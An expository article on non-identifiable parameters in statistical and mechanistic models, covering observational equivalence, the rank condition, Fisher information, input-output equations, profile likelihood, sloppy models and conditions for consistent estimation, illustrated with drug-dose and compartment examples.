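# Non-identifiable parameters in interpretable models: recovering mechanisms and estimating consistently

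## What does it mean for a model's parameters to be identifiable?

A statistical model is a collection of probability distributions, any of which might have produced the data. The model's parameters are the unknown numbers or functions that single out one distribution from the collection, such as the slope of a line or the rate at which a drug leaves the blood. A parameter is identifiable if we could work out its value if we knew the distribution of the data exactly. If two different values lead to exactly the same distribution, the parameter is non-identifiable, and we cannot tell which value is right by collecting more data of the same kind.

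People who only want forecasts can often ignore non-identifiability, because equivalent parameter values give equivalent forecasts. An interpretable model is one whose parameters or component functions people read as statements about the system it describes, so its users cannot ignore the problem. They want to learn about the mechanism, meaning the process that generated the data, including how it would respond if someone changed part of it. A doctor who reads a coefficient as the effect of a drug may be misled if a very different coefficient would have fit the same patients' data equally well.

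### From parameters to distributions and back

A parameterisation $\theta$ assigns a value to everything the model leaves unknown, and $\Theta$ is the set of parameterisations the model allows. Each $\theta$ implies a probability distribution $P_\theta$ for everything observed. An estimator is a rule that turns a sample into a guess at $\theta$ or at some part of it. It is consistent if the guess $\hat\theta_n$ from $n$ observations converges in probability to the true value, meaning that for every true value $\theta$ in $\Theta$ and every margin $\delta > 0$, the probability that $\hat\theta_n$ misses $\theta$ by more than $\delta$ goes to zero as $n$ grows.

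Two parameterisations $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are observationally equivalent if they give the same distribution, $P_\theta = P_{\theta'}$. *The Identification of Structural Characteristics* (Koopmans and Reiersol, 1950) defines a parameter as identifiable if it takes the same value in all observationally equivalent parameterisations. For a whole model to be identifiable, *Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025), a guide for systems biologists, requires the map $\theta \mapsto P_\theta$ to be injective. Different parameterisations then always give different distributions, so the distribution determines the parameters uniquely.

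A reader usually doesn't need the whole map to be injective. They may care about one coefficient and not about the variance of the noise. But one coefficient doesn't determine a distribution on its own, so there is no map from coefficients to distributions to test for injectivity. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, instead pair each value of the quantity of interest with every distribution compatible with it. The quantity is identifiable if no distribution is paired with two values.

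Inference about parameters therefore has two stages. We first infer the distribution from the observations, then the parameters from the distribution. Koopmans (1949) distinguished these stages in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*. A larger sample helps only with the first. If the distribution doesn't determine the parameters uniquely, no consistent estimator of them exists, as Lewbel (2018) points out in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of identification in econometrics. If the data have the same distribution under two different parameter values $\theta$ and $\theta'$, then so does any estimator computed from them, so it cannot converge to $\theta$ when $\theta$ is true and to $\theta'$ when $\theta'$ is true.

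### Two inputs that are always equal

Suppose that

$$Y = b_1X_1 + b_2X_2 + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is normal noise with mean zero, independent of the inputs, and that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are equal in every observation. One might imagine two drugs on sale only as a combined tablet with equal doses of each. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the doses a patient takes, and $Y$ is the fall in the patient's blood pressure. Let the truth be $(b_1, b_2) = (3, 0)$, so that the first drug does all the work and the second is inert.

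If $X$ is the common dose, the equation becomes $Y = (b_1 + b_2)X + \varepsilon$, so the two coefficients affect the data only through their sum. At a dose of 2, the parameterisations $(3, 0)$, $(0, 3)$ and $(1.5, 1.5)$ all give an average fall of $3 \cdot 2 = 6$. They also agree at every other dose, and the noise is the same, so they imply the same distribution. Every point on the line $b_1 + b_2 = 3$, including $(100, -97)$, is observationally equivalent to the true parameters.

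The sum, 3, is an identifiable combination, meaning a function of the parameters that the data determine even though they do not determine each parameter separately. An ordinary regression of $Y$ on $X$ estimates it, provided some patients take a nonzero dose. The only other identifiable functions of the two coefficients are those that can be computed from the sum. The difference between the coefficients and the sign of $b_1$ both change along the line, so the data do not determine them.

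Identifiable combinations need not be sums. Preston and colleagues give the example of the curve $\theta_1 \exp(\theta_2 x + \theta_3)$. Doubling $\theta_1$ and lowering $\theta_3$ by $\log 2$ leaves the curve unchanged. The data determine only $\theta_2$ and the product $\theta_1 e^{\theta_3}$, so $\theta_3$ is redundant.

In the tablet example, non-identifiability becomes a problem when someone asks about the drugs' separate effects. The table compares a patient on the usual equal doses with one who takes an extra unit of only the first drug, assuming that the equation describes the mechanism and not just the records.

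| $(b_1, b_2)$ | Average fall at doses (2, 2) | Average fall at doses (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 6 | 9 |
| (0, 3) | 6 | 6 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | 7.5 |
| (100, −97) | 6 | 106 |

All four rows predict equally well what happens to people who take the tablet, but they imply different effects of changing only $X_1$, which a manufacturer would need to know before dropping one of the ingredients. In *When Everyone Can Build a Model*, van Aalst, Ribeiro and Matuszyńska (2026) also distinguish prediction questions from causal ones. Held-out data from the same source can check a prediction of $Y$ after observing $X = x$, but held-out observational data cannot check a causal claim about what would happen to $Y$ if somebody set $X$ to $x$. In the tablet example, every row would have the same error on a test set of a million more patients.

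A different kind of data would help. Patients who take 2 units of the first drug and 1 of the second would show an average fall of 6 if the coefficients were $(3, 0)$, 3 if they were $(0, 3)$ and 4.5 if they were $(1.5, 1.5)$. Adding these patients to the sample makes both coefficients identifiable, although the equation has not changed. Identifiability therefore depends on both the model and how it is observed, and calling a parameter "non-identifiable" always means that it can't be identified from the measurements in question.

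An easier way to remove the ambiguity is to assume that $b_2 = 0$, which forces $b_1$ to be 3. Koopmans and Reiersol held that a model's specification should rest on prior knowledge of the phenomenon, and perhaps on simplicity, but never on the wish to make some interesting quantity identifiable. In the tablet example, setting $b_2$ to zero does not shrink the set of distributions the model can produce, so no test on people who take the tablet could count against the assumption. If the true values were $(0, 3)$, the restricted model would fit just as well, and its estimate of $b_1$ would converge to 3 with ever smaller error bars, even though the corresponding drug does nothing. *Model Identification and Non-unique Structure* (Hendry, Lu and Mizon, 2001) separates three senses of "identified" that are often confused: uniqueness, correspondence to reality, and interpretability. Assuming $b_2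 = 0$ guarantees uniqueness but not correspondence to reality.

Some identifying assumptions can be checked against the data. Koopmans and Reiersol also consider a straight line that relates two quantities, each measured with normally distributed error. If the first quantity is normal, five numbers (two means, two variances and a covariance) completely describe the distribution of the observations, and any slope can reproduce them. If it is not normal, the distribution of the observations determines the slope. An investigator can check which case applies by seeing whether the observations look normal.

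### Global and local, structural and practical

The definition so far is global, since it requires that no other parameterisation anywhere in $\Theta$ be equivalent to the true one. Local identifiability requires only that the true value have some neighbourhood with no other equivalent value in it. Lewbel gives the model $Y = (X - \theta)^2 + e$, where all we know about the error $e$ is that its mean is zero. This leaves a quadratic equation for $\theta$ with two roots. If the mean of $X$ is 1 and the true $\theta$ is 3, the other root is $-1$. No sample can rule out $-1$, but $\theta$ is still locally identified because a small neighbourhood of 3 excludes the other root. Knowing that $\theta$ is positive would rule out $-1$.

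The tablet fails even the local requirement, because $(2.99, 0.01)$ is equivalent to $(3, 0)$ and one can slide along the line in steps as small as one likes. Alsammani (2026), in *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia*, gives the general form of this contrast for differential equations. A locally identifiable parameter has finitely many values compatible with the output, and a non-identifiable one has a continuum. (Both statements allow for exceptional parameter values and starting states.)

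For differential equations, the starting state also matters because it is often unknown. Suppose a substance decays at rate $k$ from an unknown initial amount $x_0$, and an instrument measures the amount multiplied by an unknown scale $s$. The readings follow $s x_0 e^{-kt}$, so they determine $k$ and the product $s x_0$, but not $s$ or $x_0$ separately. An experimenter who weighs the substance at the start knows $x_0$ and can then recover $s$.

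A parameter is structurally identifiable if unlimited, noise-free data of the given kind would determine it, and practically identifiable if the finite, noisy data at hand determine it closely enough to be useful. Preston and colleagues illustrate the difference with the function $f(\theta) = 1 + 1/\theta$. Different values of $\theta$ always give different outputs, so $\theta$ is structurally identifiable. When $\theta$ is 1 or 2, the outputs are 2 and 1.5, which are easy to tell apart, but when $\theta$ is 100 or 200, they are 1.01 and 1.005. If each measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, we need to average 1,600 measurements to reduce the standard error to 0.0025, half the difference between those last two outputs.

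Sixteen hundred measurements may be impractical for a given laboratory, but they would be enough. No number of measurements would identify $b_1$ in the tablet example. A structurally non-identifiable parameter is therefore never practically identifiable, and a structurally identifiable one may still not be practically identifiable from the available data. The equations of a large model seldom make it obvious which of the two problems a modeller faces, and finding out usually takes algebra software or numerical checks.

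Poor identifiability may also be harmless at first. If we know only that $\theta$ is above 100, $f(\theta)$ is close to 1 whatever the exact value, so a forecast of $f$ is safe. But Preston and colleagues warn that a parameter that hardly matters under the conditions of the original data can become critical when someone uses the model under different conditions. In the tablet example, the split between $b_1$ and $b_2$ is irrelevant until the two doses no longer vary together.

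### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Many useful models are non-identifiable by the strict definition, but for harmless reasons. A mixture model, for example, describes a population as a blend of groups, each with its own distribution, when the data do not record who belongs to which group. Suppose there are two groups, centred at 0 and 10. Swapping the labels "group 1" and "group 2" changes the parameters but not the distribution of the population. Green (2017) concludes in *Introduction to finite mixtures* that one can make inferences about the blend, such as the weight of the group with the largest variance, but not about "the centre of group 1".

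Even this ambiguity can cause errors if software ignores it. A Bayesian analysis that treats the labels symmetrically gives both labellings equal weight. The average positions of group 1 and group 2 are then both 5, which describes neither group. *Bayesian Inference on Mixtures of Distributions* (2008) warns that such averages can fall where the probability is very low.

Neural networks have the same kind of freedom on a larger scale. A hidden unit is an intermediate quantity that the network computes from its inputs and passes on. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 orderings, all of which give the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys these transformations and similar ones. In tanh networks,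 one can flip the signs of all weights into and out of a unit without changing the function. In networks that use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, one can double a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones.

Parameters are "identifiable up to" a group of transformations if any two parameter settings that give the same function are related by one of those transformations. Under known conditions, tanh networks are identifiable up to reordering of units and sign flips. ReLU networks can have redundancy beyond reordering and rescaling. For example, a single unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(ax + b)$ outputs zero for every input at both $(a, b) = (0, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$, but no reordering or rescaling turns one setting into the other.

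An ambiguity in the parameters is harmless if the quantity that a reader interprets stays the same across all equivalent parameterisations. Swapping two hidden units is harmless because "hidden unit 7" refers only to a position in a list. Going from $(3, 0)$ to $(0, 3)$ in the tablet example is also a swap, but $X_1$ and $X_2$ are different chemicals, so swapping their coefficients moves the effect from one cause to another. The positions of the two groups in the mixture are identifiable as an unordered pair, but the coefficient of the first drug is not identifiable. Neither is the size of a single incoming weight in a ReLU network, since rescaling can change it without changing the function the network computes, which is one reason not to read it as a measure of importance.

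### One problem under several names

Economists encountered the harmful kind early. Lewbel traces the textbook case to Philip Wright, who noticed in 1915 that an apparent demand curve for pig iron sloped upwards, as if buyers wanted more at higher prices. Demand had shifted while supply conditions stayed the same, so the price and quantity data traced out the supply curve. Basse and Bojinov credit Koopmans with the later term "identifiability". In biology the usual term is structural identifiability, which Bellman and Åström (1970) introduced in *On Structural Identifiability* for the question of how far measurements of a system's inputs and outputs can reveal its internal structure.

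Hydrologists use a related term, equifinality. *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis* (Beven, 2005) takes the word from geomorphology, where it means that similar landforms can arise from quite different processes, and from Ludwig von Bertalanffy's general systems theory. Beven's usage is looser than statistical non-identifiability in two respects. It covers whole model structures as well as parameter values, and it includes every model that fits acceptably given the errors in the data, without requiring exact equivalence. Beven also objects to treating non-uniqueness as merely an obstacle to finding the one optimal model. He expects it to be normal for models as complex as those of river catchments.

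Machine learning researchers came to the subject through failures in deployment. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data. They trained deep networks for tasks in computer vision, medical imaging, language and the analysis of health records, varying only choices such as the random seed. The networks performed similarly on ordinary held-out data but differed on tests that probed behaviour outside it. Related work in machine learning uses the term "Rashomon effect". Like equifinality, these terms include near-ties, some of which a larger sample would break. An exact tie, such as the one between $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$, remains no matter how many more observations with $X_1 = X_2$ are added.

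## How is identifiability established?

One counterexample, such as the pair $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$ for the tablet, is enough to show that a parameter is non-identifiable. Showing that a parameter is identifiable is harder because it requires ruling out every such pair. Sometimes algebra does this for all parameter values at once. When the algebra is too hard, researchers can use tests that cover only the neighbourhood of one value, or only the data set at hand.

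### The rank condition

The direct approach is to suppose that two parameterisations imply the same distribution and then prove that they must be equal. In linear regression this takes a few lines. Let $X$ be the design matrix, with one row for each observation and one column for each input, and let

$$Y = Xb + \varepsilon,$$

where the errors in $\varepsilon$ are independent and normal with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. If $b$ and $b'$ imply the same distribution for $Y$, they imply the same mean, so $Xb = Xb'$ and $X(b - b') = 0$. Now suppose that no column of $X$ is a weighted sum of the other columns. Then $Xv = 0$ only if $v = 0$, so $b = b'$.

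This requirement on the columns is called the rank condition, and it is necessary as well as sufficient. If it fails, some nonzero $v$ satisfies $Xv = 0$, and $b + v$ implies the same distribution as $b$. For the tablet, the two columns are equal and $v = (1, -1)$. Adding a single patient with doses $(2, 1)$ makes the condition hold. Preston and colleagues note that a study with fewer observations than coefficients can never satisfy the condition.

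The rank condition applies to every possible value of the coefficients, but it doesn't measure how close the columns are to being linearly dependent. If every patient took 2 units of each drug, except one who took 2.001 units of the second, both coefficients would be identifiable, but their estimates would be too imprecise to be useful.

### The Fisher information matrix

For nonlinear models, we often can't solve the equation $P_\theta = P_{\theta'}$. We can usually still differentiate. Let $f_\theta(y)$ be the probability density of an observation $y$. The score is the gradient of $\log f_\theta(y)$ with respect to the parameters, and the Fisher information matrix is its covariance when $\theta$ is the true value:

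$$I(\theta) = \mathrm{Cov}_\theta\left[\nabla_\theta \log f_\theta(Y)\right].$$

In a smooth enough model, moving from the true $\theta$ to a nearby $\theta + \delta$ lowers the expected log-likelihood by about $\tfrac12 \delta^\top I(\theta)\,\delta$, so $I(\theta)$ measures how sharply the expected log-likelihood curves around $\theta$. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector.

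Take a patient who gets a dose $x$ of each drug in the tablet, and treat $\sigma^2$ as known. Up to a constant, the log-density is $-(y - (b_1 + b_2)x)^2 / 2\sigma^2$. Its derivative with respect to either coefficient is $x\varepsilon/\sigma^2$, so

$$I(b_1, b_2) = \frac{x^2}{\sigma^2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With $x = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$, the eigenvalues are 8 in the direction $(1, 1)$, which changes the sum of the coefficients, and 0 in the direction $(1, -1)$, which doesn't. Information from independent patients adds up, so more patients on the tablet increase the 8 and leave the 0 where it is. A patient with doses $(2, 1)$ contributes a different matrix, and the total for one patient of each kind is

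$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 6 \\ 6 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix's determinant is $8 \cdot 5 - 6 \cdot 6 = 4$, so the matrix is nonsingular and has no zero eigenvalue. In this linear model, its inverse gives the variances of the estimates. With only these two patients, the standard error is 0.5 for the sum of the coefficients, about 1.1 for $b_1$ and about 1.4 for $b_2$.

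Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, turned this pattern into a general test by proving that, under weak regularity conditions, a parameter vector is locally identifiable if and only if its information matrix is nonsingular. The model must be regular, which roughly means that $\Theta$ is an open set, the density changes smoothly with $\theta$, the range of possible observations doesn't depend on $\theta$, and the matrix is finite and continuous. The parameter vector must also be a regular point, which means that the matrix has the same rank throughout some neighbourhood of that point.

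One half of the proof starts from a $\theta$ that is not locally identifiable, so there are equivalent values arbitrarily close to it. For every observation, the log-density is the same at these values as at $\theta$, so its slope at $\theta$ is zero in some direction from which they approach. The score therefore has no variance in that direction, and the Fisher information matrix is singular.

For the other half, suppose that the matrix is singular and has constant rank around $\theta$. Then at each nearby point, the score is always zero in some direction. Because the rank is constant, we can choose these directions to vary smoothly and join up into a curve. The density doesn't change along the curve, so all its points are observationally equivalent. For the tablet, the curve is the line $b_1 + b_2 = 3$.

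The result is only local because derivatives at one point do not determine how the model behaves at distant points. Suppose $Y$ is normal with mean $\theta^2$ and variance 1. The Fisher information is $4\theta^2$, which equals 4 at $\theta = 1$, so 1 is locally identifiable, but $\theta = -1$ gives the same distribution.

The same example shows why the point has to be regular. At $\theta = 0$ the information is zero, yet no other value gives a mean of zero, so 0 is identifiable. Rothenberg's theorem doesn't apply there, since the rank is 0 at that point and 1 at all its neighbours. *Identification in Parametric Models: The Minimum Hellinger Distance Criterion* (2022) uses this example, along with one in which the model itself is irregular. If $Y$ is uniform between 0 and $\theta$, the score is the constant $-1/\theta$ and has no variance, but the distribution plainly determines $\theta$,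 which is the largest value $Y$ can take. A nonsingular matrix thus proves local identifiability in any regular model, while a singular one proves non-identifiability only at regular points. (Estimators can also converge unusually slowly where an identifiable parameter has zero information.)

In some models the local result extends to the whole parameter space. For linear regression the matrix is $X^\top X/\sigma^2$, which doesn't depend on $b$, so the coefficients are globally identifiable whenever it is nonsingular. *Rothenberg (1971)*, a set of notes on the original paper, lists two further cases. In an exponential family, where the log-density is linear in the parameters apart from a term that doesn't involve the data, the parameters are globally identifiable if the matrix is nonsingular throughout a convex set containing $\Theta$. In the second case, each parameter equals the mean of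 some known function of the observations, so two different parameter values can't share a distribution, and no condition on the matrix is needed.

Researchers usually calculate the matrix for a large model numerically, and rounding error makes the test less reliable. According to *Delineating Parameter Unidentifiabilities in Complex Models* (2016), one can't distinguish a true zero eigenvalue from a very small positive one in a numerically generated matrix. Symbolic methods avoid this problem.

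### Eliminating the unmeasured variables

Differential equation models often include quantities that nobody measures. Suppose that $X_1$ is the amount of a drug in the blood and $X_2$ the amount in some tissue, with

$$\dot X_1 = bX_2 - aX_1$$

for the blood and

$$\dot X_2 = cX_1 - dX_2$$

for the tissue, where a dot means a rate of change over time. The drug leaves the blood at rate $a$ and the tissue at rate $d$, and $b$ and $c$ are the rates of transfer into the blood and into the tissue. We observe only $X_1$, and we don't know how much drug was in the tissue at the start. Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models*, use these equations to illustrate the differential-algebra method before they extend it to unknown functions.

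The method removes $X_2$ by differentiation and substitution. Differentiating the first equation gives

$$\ddot X_1 = -a\dot X_1 + b\dot X_2 = -a\dot X_1 + bcX_1 - d\,(bX_2).$$

The first equation also gives $bX_2 = \dot X_1 + aX_1$. Substituting this and collecting terms, we get

$$\ddot X_1 + (a + d)\dot X_1 + (ad - bc)X_1 = 0.$$

This is the input-output equation, which contains only parameters and things we can observe. (There is no input here, but a known infusion into the blood would also appear in the equation.) For almost all starting amounts, $X_1$ is a mixture of two exponentials, and such a curve satisfies only one equation of this form. A perfect record of $X_1$ therefore determines both $a + d$ and $ad - bc$.

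The record determines nothing else about the parameters, because the solution of the equation depends only on those two numbers and on the initial level and slope of $X_1$. The initial slope is $-aX_1(0) + bX_2(0)$, and as long as $b$ isn't zero, we can give it any value by adjusting the unknown $X_2(0)$. So any two parameterisations that agree on $a + d$ and $ad - bc$ can produce the same record.

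Compare $(a, b, c, d) = (1, 1, 1, 3)$ with $(2, 1, 2, 2)$. The sum $a + d$ is 4 in both cases, and $ad - bc$ is $3 - 1 = 2$ in one and $4 - 2 = 2$ in the other. If $X_1$ starts at 1 and the tissue starts empty, the rates $(1, 1, 1, 3)$ give an initial slope of $-1$. The rates $(2, 1, 2, 2)$ give the same slope if the tissue starts with 1 unit. In both cases the blood level is then about

$$X_1(t) = 0.854\,e^{-0.586t} + 0.146\,e^{-3.414t}.$$

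The two parameterisations imply that the tissue destroys the drug at different rates. With $(1, 1, 1, 3)$, drug leaves the tissue at rate 3 and a third of it returns to the blood, so the tissue destroys the drug at rate 2. With $(2, 1, 2, 2)$, the tissue destroys it at rate 1. The ambiguity arises because the blood record doesn't determine what the hidden variable is. Replacing $X_2$ by $Z = X_1 + X_2$ in the equations with rates $(1, 1, 1, 3)$ gives the equations with rates $(2, 1, 2, 2)$.

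Knowing the starting state can help. If the patient has never taken the drug, $X_2(0) = 0$ and the initial slope is $-aX_1(0)$, which reveals $a$. We can then work out $d$ and the product $bc$. A known nonzero amount in the tissue would be less useful, because the slope would give one equation linking $a$ and $b$, and neither could be worked out separately. Alsammani warns about this kind of exception. The StructuralIdentifiability.jl package treats starting values as unknown by default and can treat them as known but generic, but neither result necessarily holds for a special value such as zero.

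With more variables, computer algebra does the elimination, and the question becomes which parameters one can calculate from the coefficients. *Input-output equivalence and identifiability* (2013) states as a theorem that the parameters are globally identifiable if and only if different parameter values always give different coefficients. *Parameter identifiability and input-output equations* (2020) qualifies this. It proves that every identifiable function of the parameters is also identifiable from the input-output equations, but a function identifiable from the equations may not be identifiable from a single experiment.

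For example, suppose that one instrument reads a quantity $y_1$ that stays constant during an experiment, and another reads $y_2 = py_1 + q$. The coefficients include $p$ and $q$, so the method would classify both as identifiable. But one experiment gives only one point on the line, and a second point, from an experiment with a different $y_1$, is needed to determine the slope and intercept. According to Alsammani, the coefficients generate exactly the functions that are identifiable from several independent experiments, and one experiment is enough only under an extra condition. *Input-output equations and identifiability of linear ODE models* (2019) shows that the method is sound for linear compartment models, which include the blood and tissue example.

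Standard algebra programs require equations built from ratios of polynomials, so the modeller must first transform any model with an unknown exponent. Large nonlinear systems can require a great deal of computation. A finding that the parameters are identifiable also assumes perfect data.

### Profile likelihood

With real data, the usual shortcut is to invert the Fisher information matrix at the best fit to get standard errors. This treats the log-likelihood as a parabola, which can be badly wrong. Take the function $f(\theta) = 1 + 1/\theta$ from the previous section, with $\theta$ positive, and suppose that the average of many measurements is 1.01 with a standard error of 0.01. The best estimate is $\theta = 100$. The Fisher information there is 0.0001, which gives a standard error of 100 and a 95% interval from $-96$ to 296. But $\theta = 1000$ predicts 1.001, which is less than one standard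 error from the measurement, and the predictions for all larger values of $\theta$ are also within one standard error. The data therefore set no upper limit on $\theta$, and the limit of 296 comes only from the parabolic approximation.

Raue, Kreutz and colleagues (2009), in *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models*, proposed using the profile likelihood instead. If $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, the profile for parameter $\theta_i$ is

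$$p_i(\theta_i) = \max_{\theta_j,\ j \neq i} \ell(\theta),$$

the best fit attainable when we fix $\theta_i$ and let all the other parameters adjust. To calculate it, they start at the overall best fit and proceed as follows:

1. Move $\theta_i$ a small step up or down.
2. Refit all the other parameters.
3. Repeat until the fit has worsened by more than a chosen threshold or the maximum number of steps is reached, then do the same in the other direction.

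The steps are longer where the likelihood is flat and shorter where it is steep. By default, each step is sized to change the likelihood by a tenth of the threshold. In a test model with up to twenty free parameters, the total running time grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 1.6 or 1.8, depending on how many quantities were observed.

For an approximate 95% interval, the threshold is a drop of 1.92 in the log-likelihood. In large samples, twice the drop between the best fit and the true value follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 (twice 1.92) only 5% of the time. In the example with $f(\theta)$, the log-likelihood falls by 1.92 when $\theta$ decreases to about 34, but by only 0.5 as $\theta$ goes to infinity, so the 95% interval starts at about 34 and has no upper limit.

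*Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations* (Loman and Baker, 2025) describes how to read the resulting curves. A completely flat profile indicates structural non-identifiability. For the tablet, we can fix $b_1$ at any value and get an equally good fit, because refitting $b_2$ restores the sum. A broad plateau indicates practical non-identifiability, because a wide range of values fits almost equally well. A sharp peak means only values near the best fit are consistent with the data.

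Raue and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a parameter with a unique best value is practically non-identifiable only if its confidence interval is infinite in at least one direction. A parameter with an interval from 1 to 10,000 would therefore count as identifiable, though few users would find that precise enough.

They tried the method on a model of a signalling pathway in which the protein STAT is activated at the cell membrane, forms pairs, enters the nucleus and returns. The model had seven unknown parameters. Four had flat profiles: the initial amount of STAT, the rate at which it forms pairs, and the scale factors of two instruments that measured STAT only in arbitrary units. As the initial amount varied, the refitted values of the other three changed so that the product of each with the initial amount stayed constant. The refitted values therefore showed which combinations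 of parameters were identifiable, as well as which individual parameters weren't.

The rate of entry into the nucleus had a best value but no upper limit. An interval based on curvature would have put it between about 0.07 and 1.4. Adding two hypothetical measurements, of the initial concentration and of the fraction of activated STAT that had formed pairs after 20 minutes, made all seven parameters structurally identifiable. Only the pairing rate was still practically non-identifiable.

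Curvature can also make intervals too wide. The Fisher approximation leaves out a term that depends on the gaps between the data and the fitted curve, and *Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling* (2026) finds that this happens when the term is large compared with the information. Profiles avoid the approximation but depend on the refitting. If the optimiser gets stuck in a poor local solution, it misses a better fit and the interval comes out too narrow. A profile that looks flat over the range explored might also bend further out, so it is evidence of structural non-identifiability but not proof.

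### Sloppy models

*Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) provides evidence on how common poor practical identifiability is. It examined 17 published models of processes such as metabolism, cell division and circadian rhythms, each with between about ten and more than 200 parameters, and calculated how much the predicted time courses changed as the parameters moved away from their published values. With the parameters on a logarithmic scale, the matrix describing these changes is the Fisher information matrix for ideal data.

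In all but one model, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest. The uncertainty in a combination of parameters is proportional to one over the square root of its eigenvalue, so some combinations were over a thousand times less certain than others. The eigenvalues were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no clear gap between the combinations that mattered and those that didn't. Such models are called "sloppy". Even with 100 simulated data points per parameter, each accurate to 10%, most of the models had many parameters that were uncertain by more than 100%.

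Gutenkunst and colleagues concluded that modellers should focus on predictions rather than parameters. Their best example was an earlier model of growth-factor signalling with 48 parameters, fitted to 68 data points. Every parameter's 95% interval spanned more than a factor of 50, which is too wide to help someone who wants to know a reaction rate. The model still made tight predictions about how cells would respond to interventions, and experiments confirmed some of them.

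Others objected that sloppiness doesn't make parameters impossible to estimate. Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2014), in *Sloppy models can be identifiable*, tested six models regarded as sloppy, including the one with 48 parameters, and found all of them at least locally structurally identifiable. For a simulated chain of 14 reactions, well-chosen additional experiments reduced the average confidence interval to 4.7% and the widest to 10.5%, although the model remained sloppy.

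Sloppiness concerns the ratio between eigenvalues, while precision depends on their size. With parameters on a logarithmic scale, eigenvalues of $10^{10}$ and $10^4$ give standard errors of about 0.001% and 1%, so the model is sloppy but its estimates are precise. Eigenvalues of 0.02 and 0.01 are nearly equal, so that model is not sloppy, but neither parameter combination is known to within a factor of a thousand. Making a model less sloppy can even be the wrong goal. When Chis and colleagues designed experiments for a six-gene network, the design that minimised sloppiness gave an average interval of 22.8%. A design that maximised the smallest eigenvalue gave 16.9%, although its ratio of smallest to largest eigenvalue was about 24 times worse. *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018) describes it as understood that sloppiness is related to practical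 identifiability but is not equivalent to either practical or structural identifiability.

Some researchers use sloppiness to simplify models. *Why the Swing Parameters Are Sloppy* (2026), which studies models of electrical generators, describes one method. It moves the parameters in the least certain direction until one reaches a limit, such as zero or infinity, and then rewrites the model at that limit. Applied to $1 + 1/\theta$ with the measurements above, this would send $\theta$ to infinity and leave the constant 1, which fits the data almost as well. The simplified model has no poorly determined parameter, but it gives no information about $\theta$.

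The alternative is to design better experiments, but this also carries a risk. For the 48-parameter signalling model, an earlier group had selected five experiments from more than 160,000 candidates and calculated that they would determine every parameter to within 10%. *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* (White, Tolman and colleagues, 2016) simulated those experiments with a more detailed, 70-parameter model of the same pathway, then fitted the original model to the results. A good fit would have had a squared error of about 7,000, but no fit got below 96,000. Details that the smaller model leaves out had affected the results of the five experiments. The smaller model's parameters were still fairly well constrained, with estimated errors below about 40%, but its predictions had become useless.

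## When does an estimator converge to the true parameters?

More data are useful only if the estimator approaches the truth as data accumulate. Identifiability is necessary for this, but some identifiable parameters have no consistent estimator, and others have estimators that converge too slowly to be of much use. We can still estimate some quantities consistently in models that aren't identifiable.

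### Why identifiability is necessary

We have already seen that an estimator can't converge to the truth under each of two observationally equivalent parameterisations. A short inequality proves this and shows how far off the estimator must be. Suppose that $\theta$ and $\theta'$ imply the same distribution $P$ for the data at every sample size, and that we want to know a quantity $g$ that differs between them. Let $T_n$ be any estimator of $g$, and let $\delta$ be half the distance between $g(\theta)$ and $g(\theta')$. No number lies within less than $\delta$ of both values, so

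$$P(|T_n - g(\theta)| < \delta) + P(|T_n - g(\theta')| < \delta) \le 1.$$

A consistent estimator would need both probabilities to tend to 1, but at least one of them is always a half or less. In the tablet example, $b_1$ is 3 under $(3, 0)$ and 0 under $(0, 3)$, so $\delta = 1.5$. Under at least one of these parameterisations, any estimate of $b_1$ is wrong by 1.5 or more at least half the time, however many patients the study has. The proof makes no assumption about how we calculate $T_n$, so it holds for any algorithm.

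### Conditions that guarantee consistency

Maximum likelihood, least squares and many other methods choose the parameters $\theta$ that maximise a function $Q_n(\theta)$ of the data. This function is the average log-likelihood per observation for maximum likelihood, and minus the average squared error for least squares. As the sample grows, $Q_n$ usually approaches a fixed function $Q_0$, and we want the maximiser $\hat\theta_n$ of $Q_n$ to approach the true value $\theta_0$.

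Newey and McFadden (1994), in *Large Sample Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*, prove that it does under four conditions, in a theorem modelled on Wald's 1949 result for maximum likelihood:

1. $Q_0$ has a unique maximum at $\theta_0$.
2. The parameter space $\Theta$ is compact, which for a finite list of numbers means that it is bounded and includes its own boundary.
3. $Q_0$ is continuous.
4. $Q_n$ converges to $Q_0$ uniformly, meaning that the largest gap between them anywhere in $\Theta$ tends to zero in probability.

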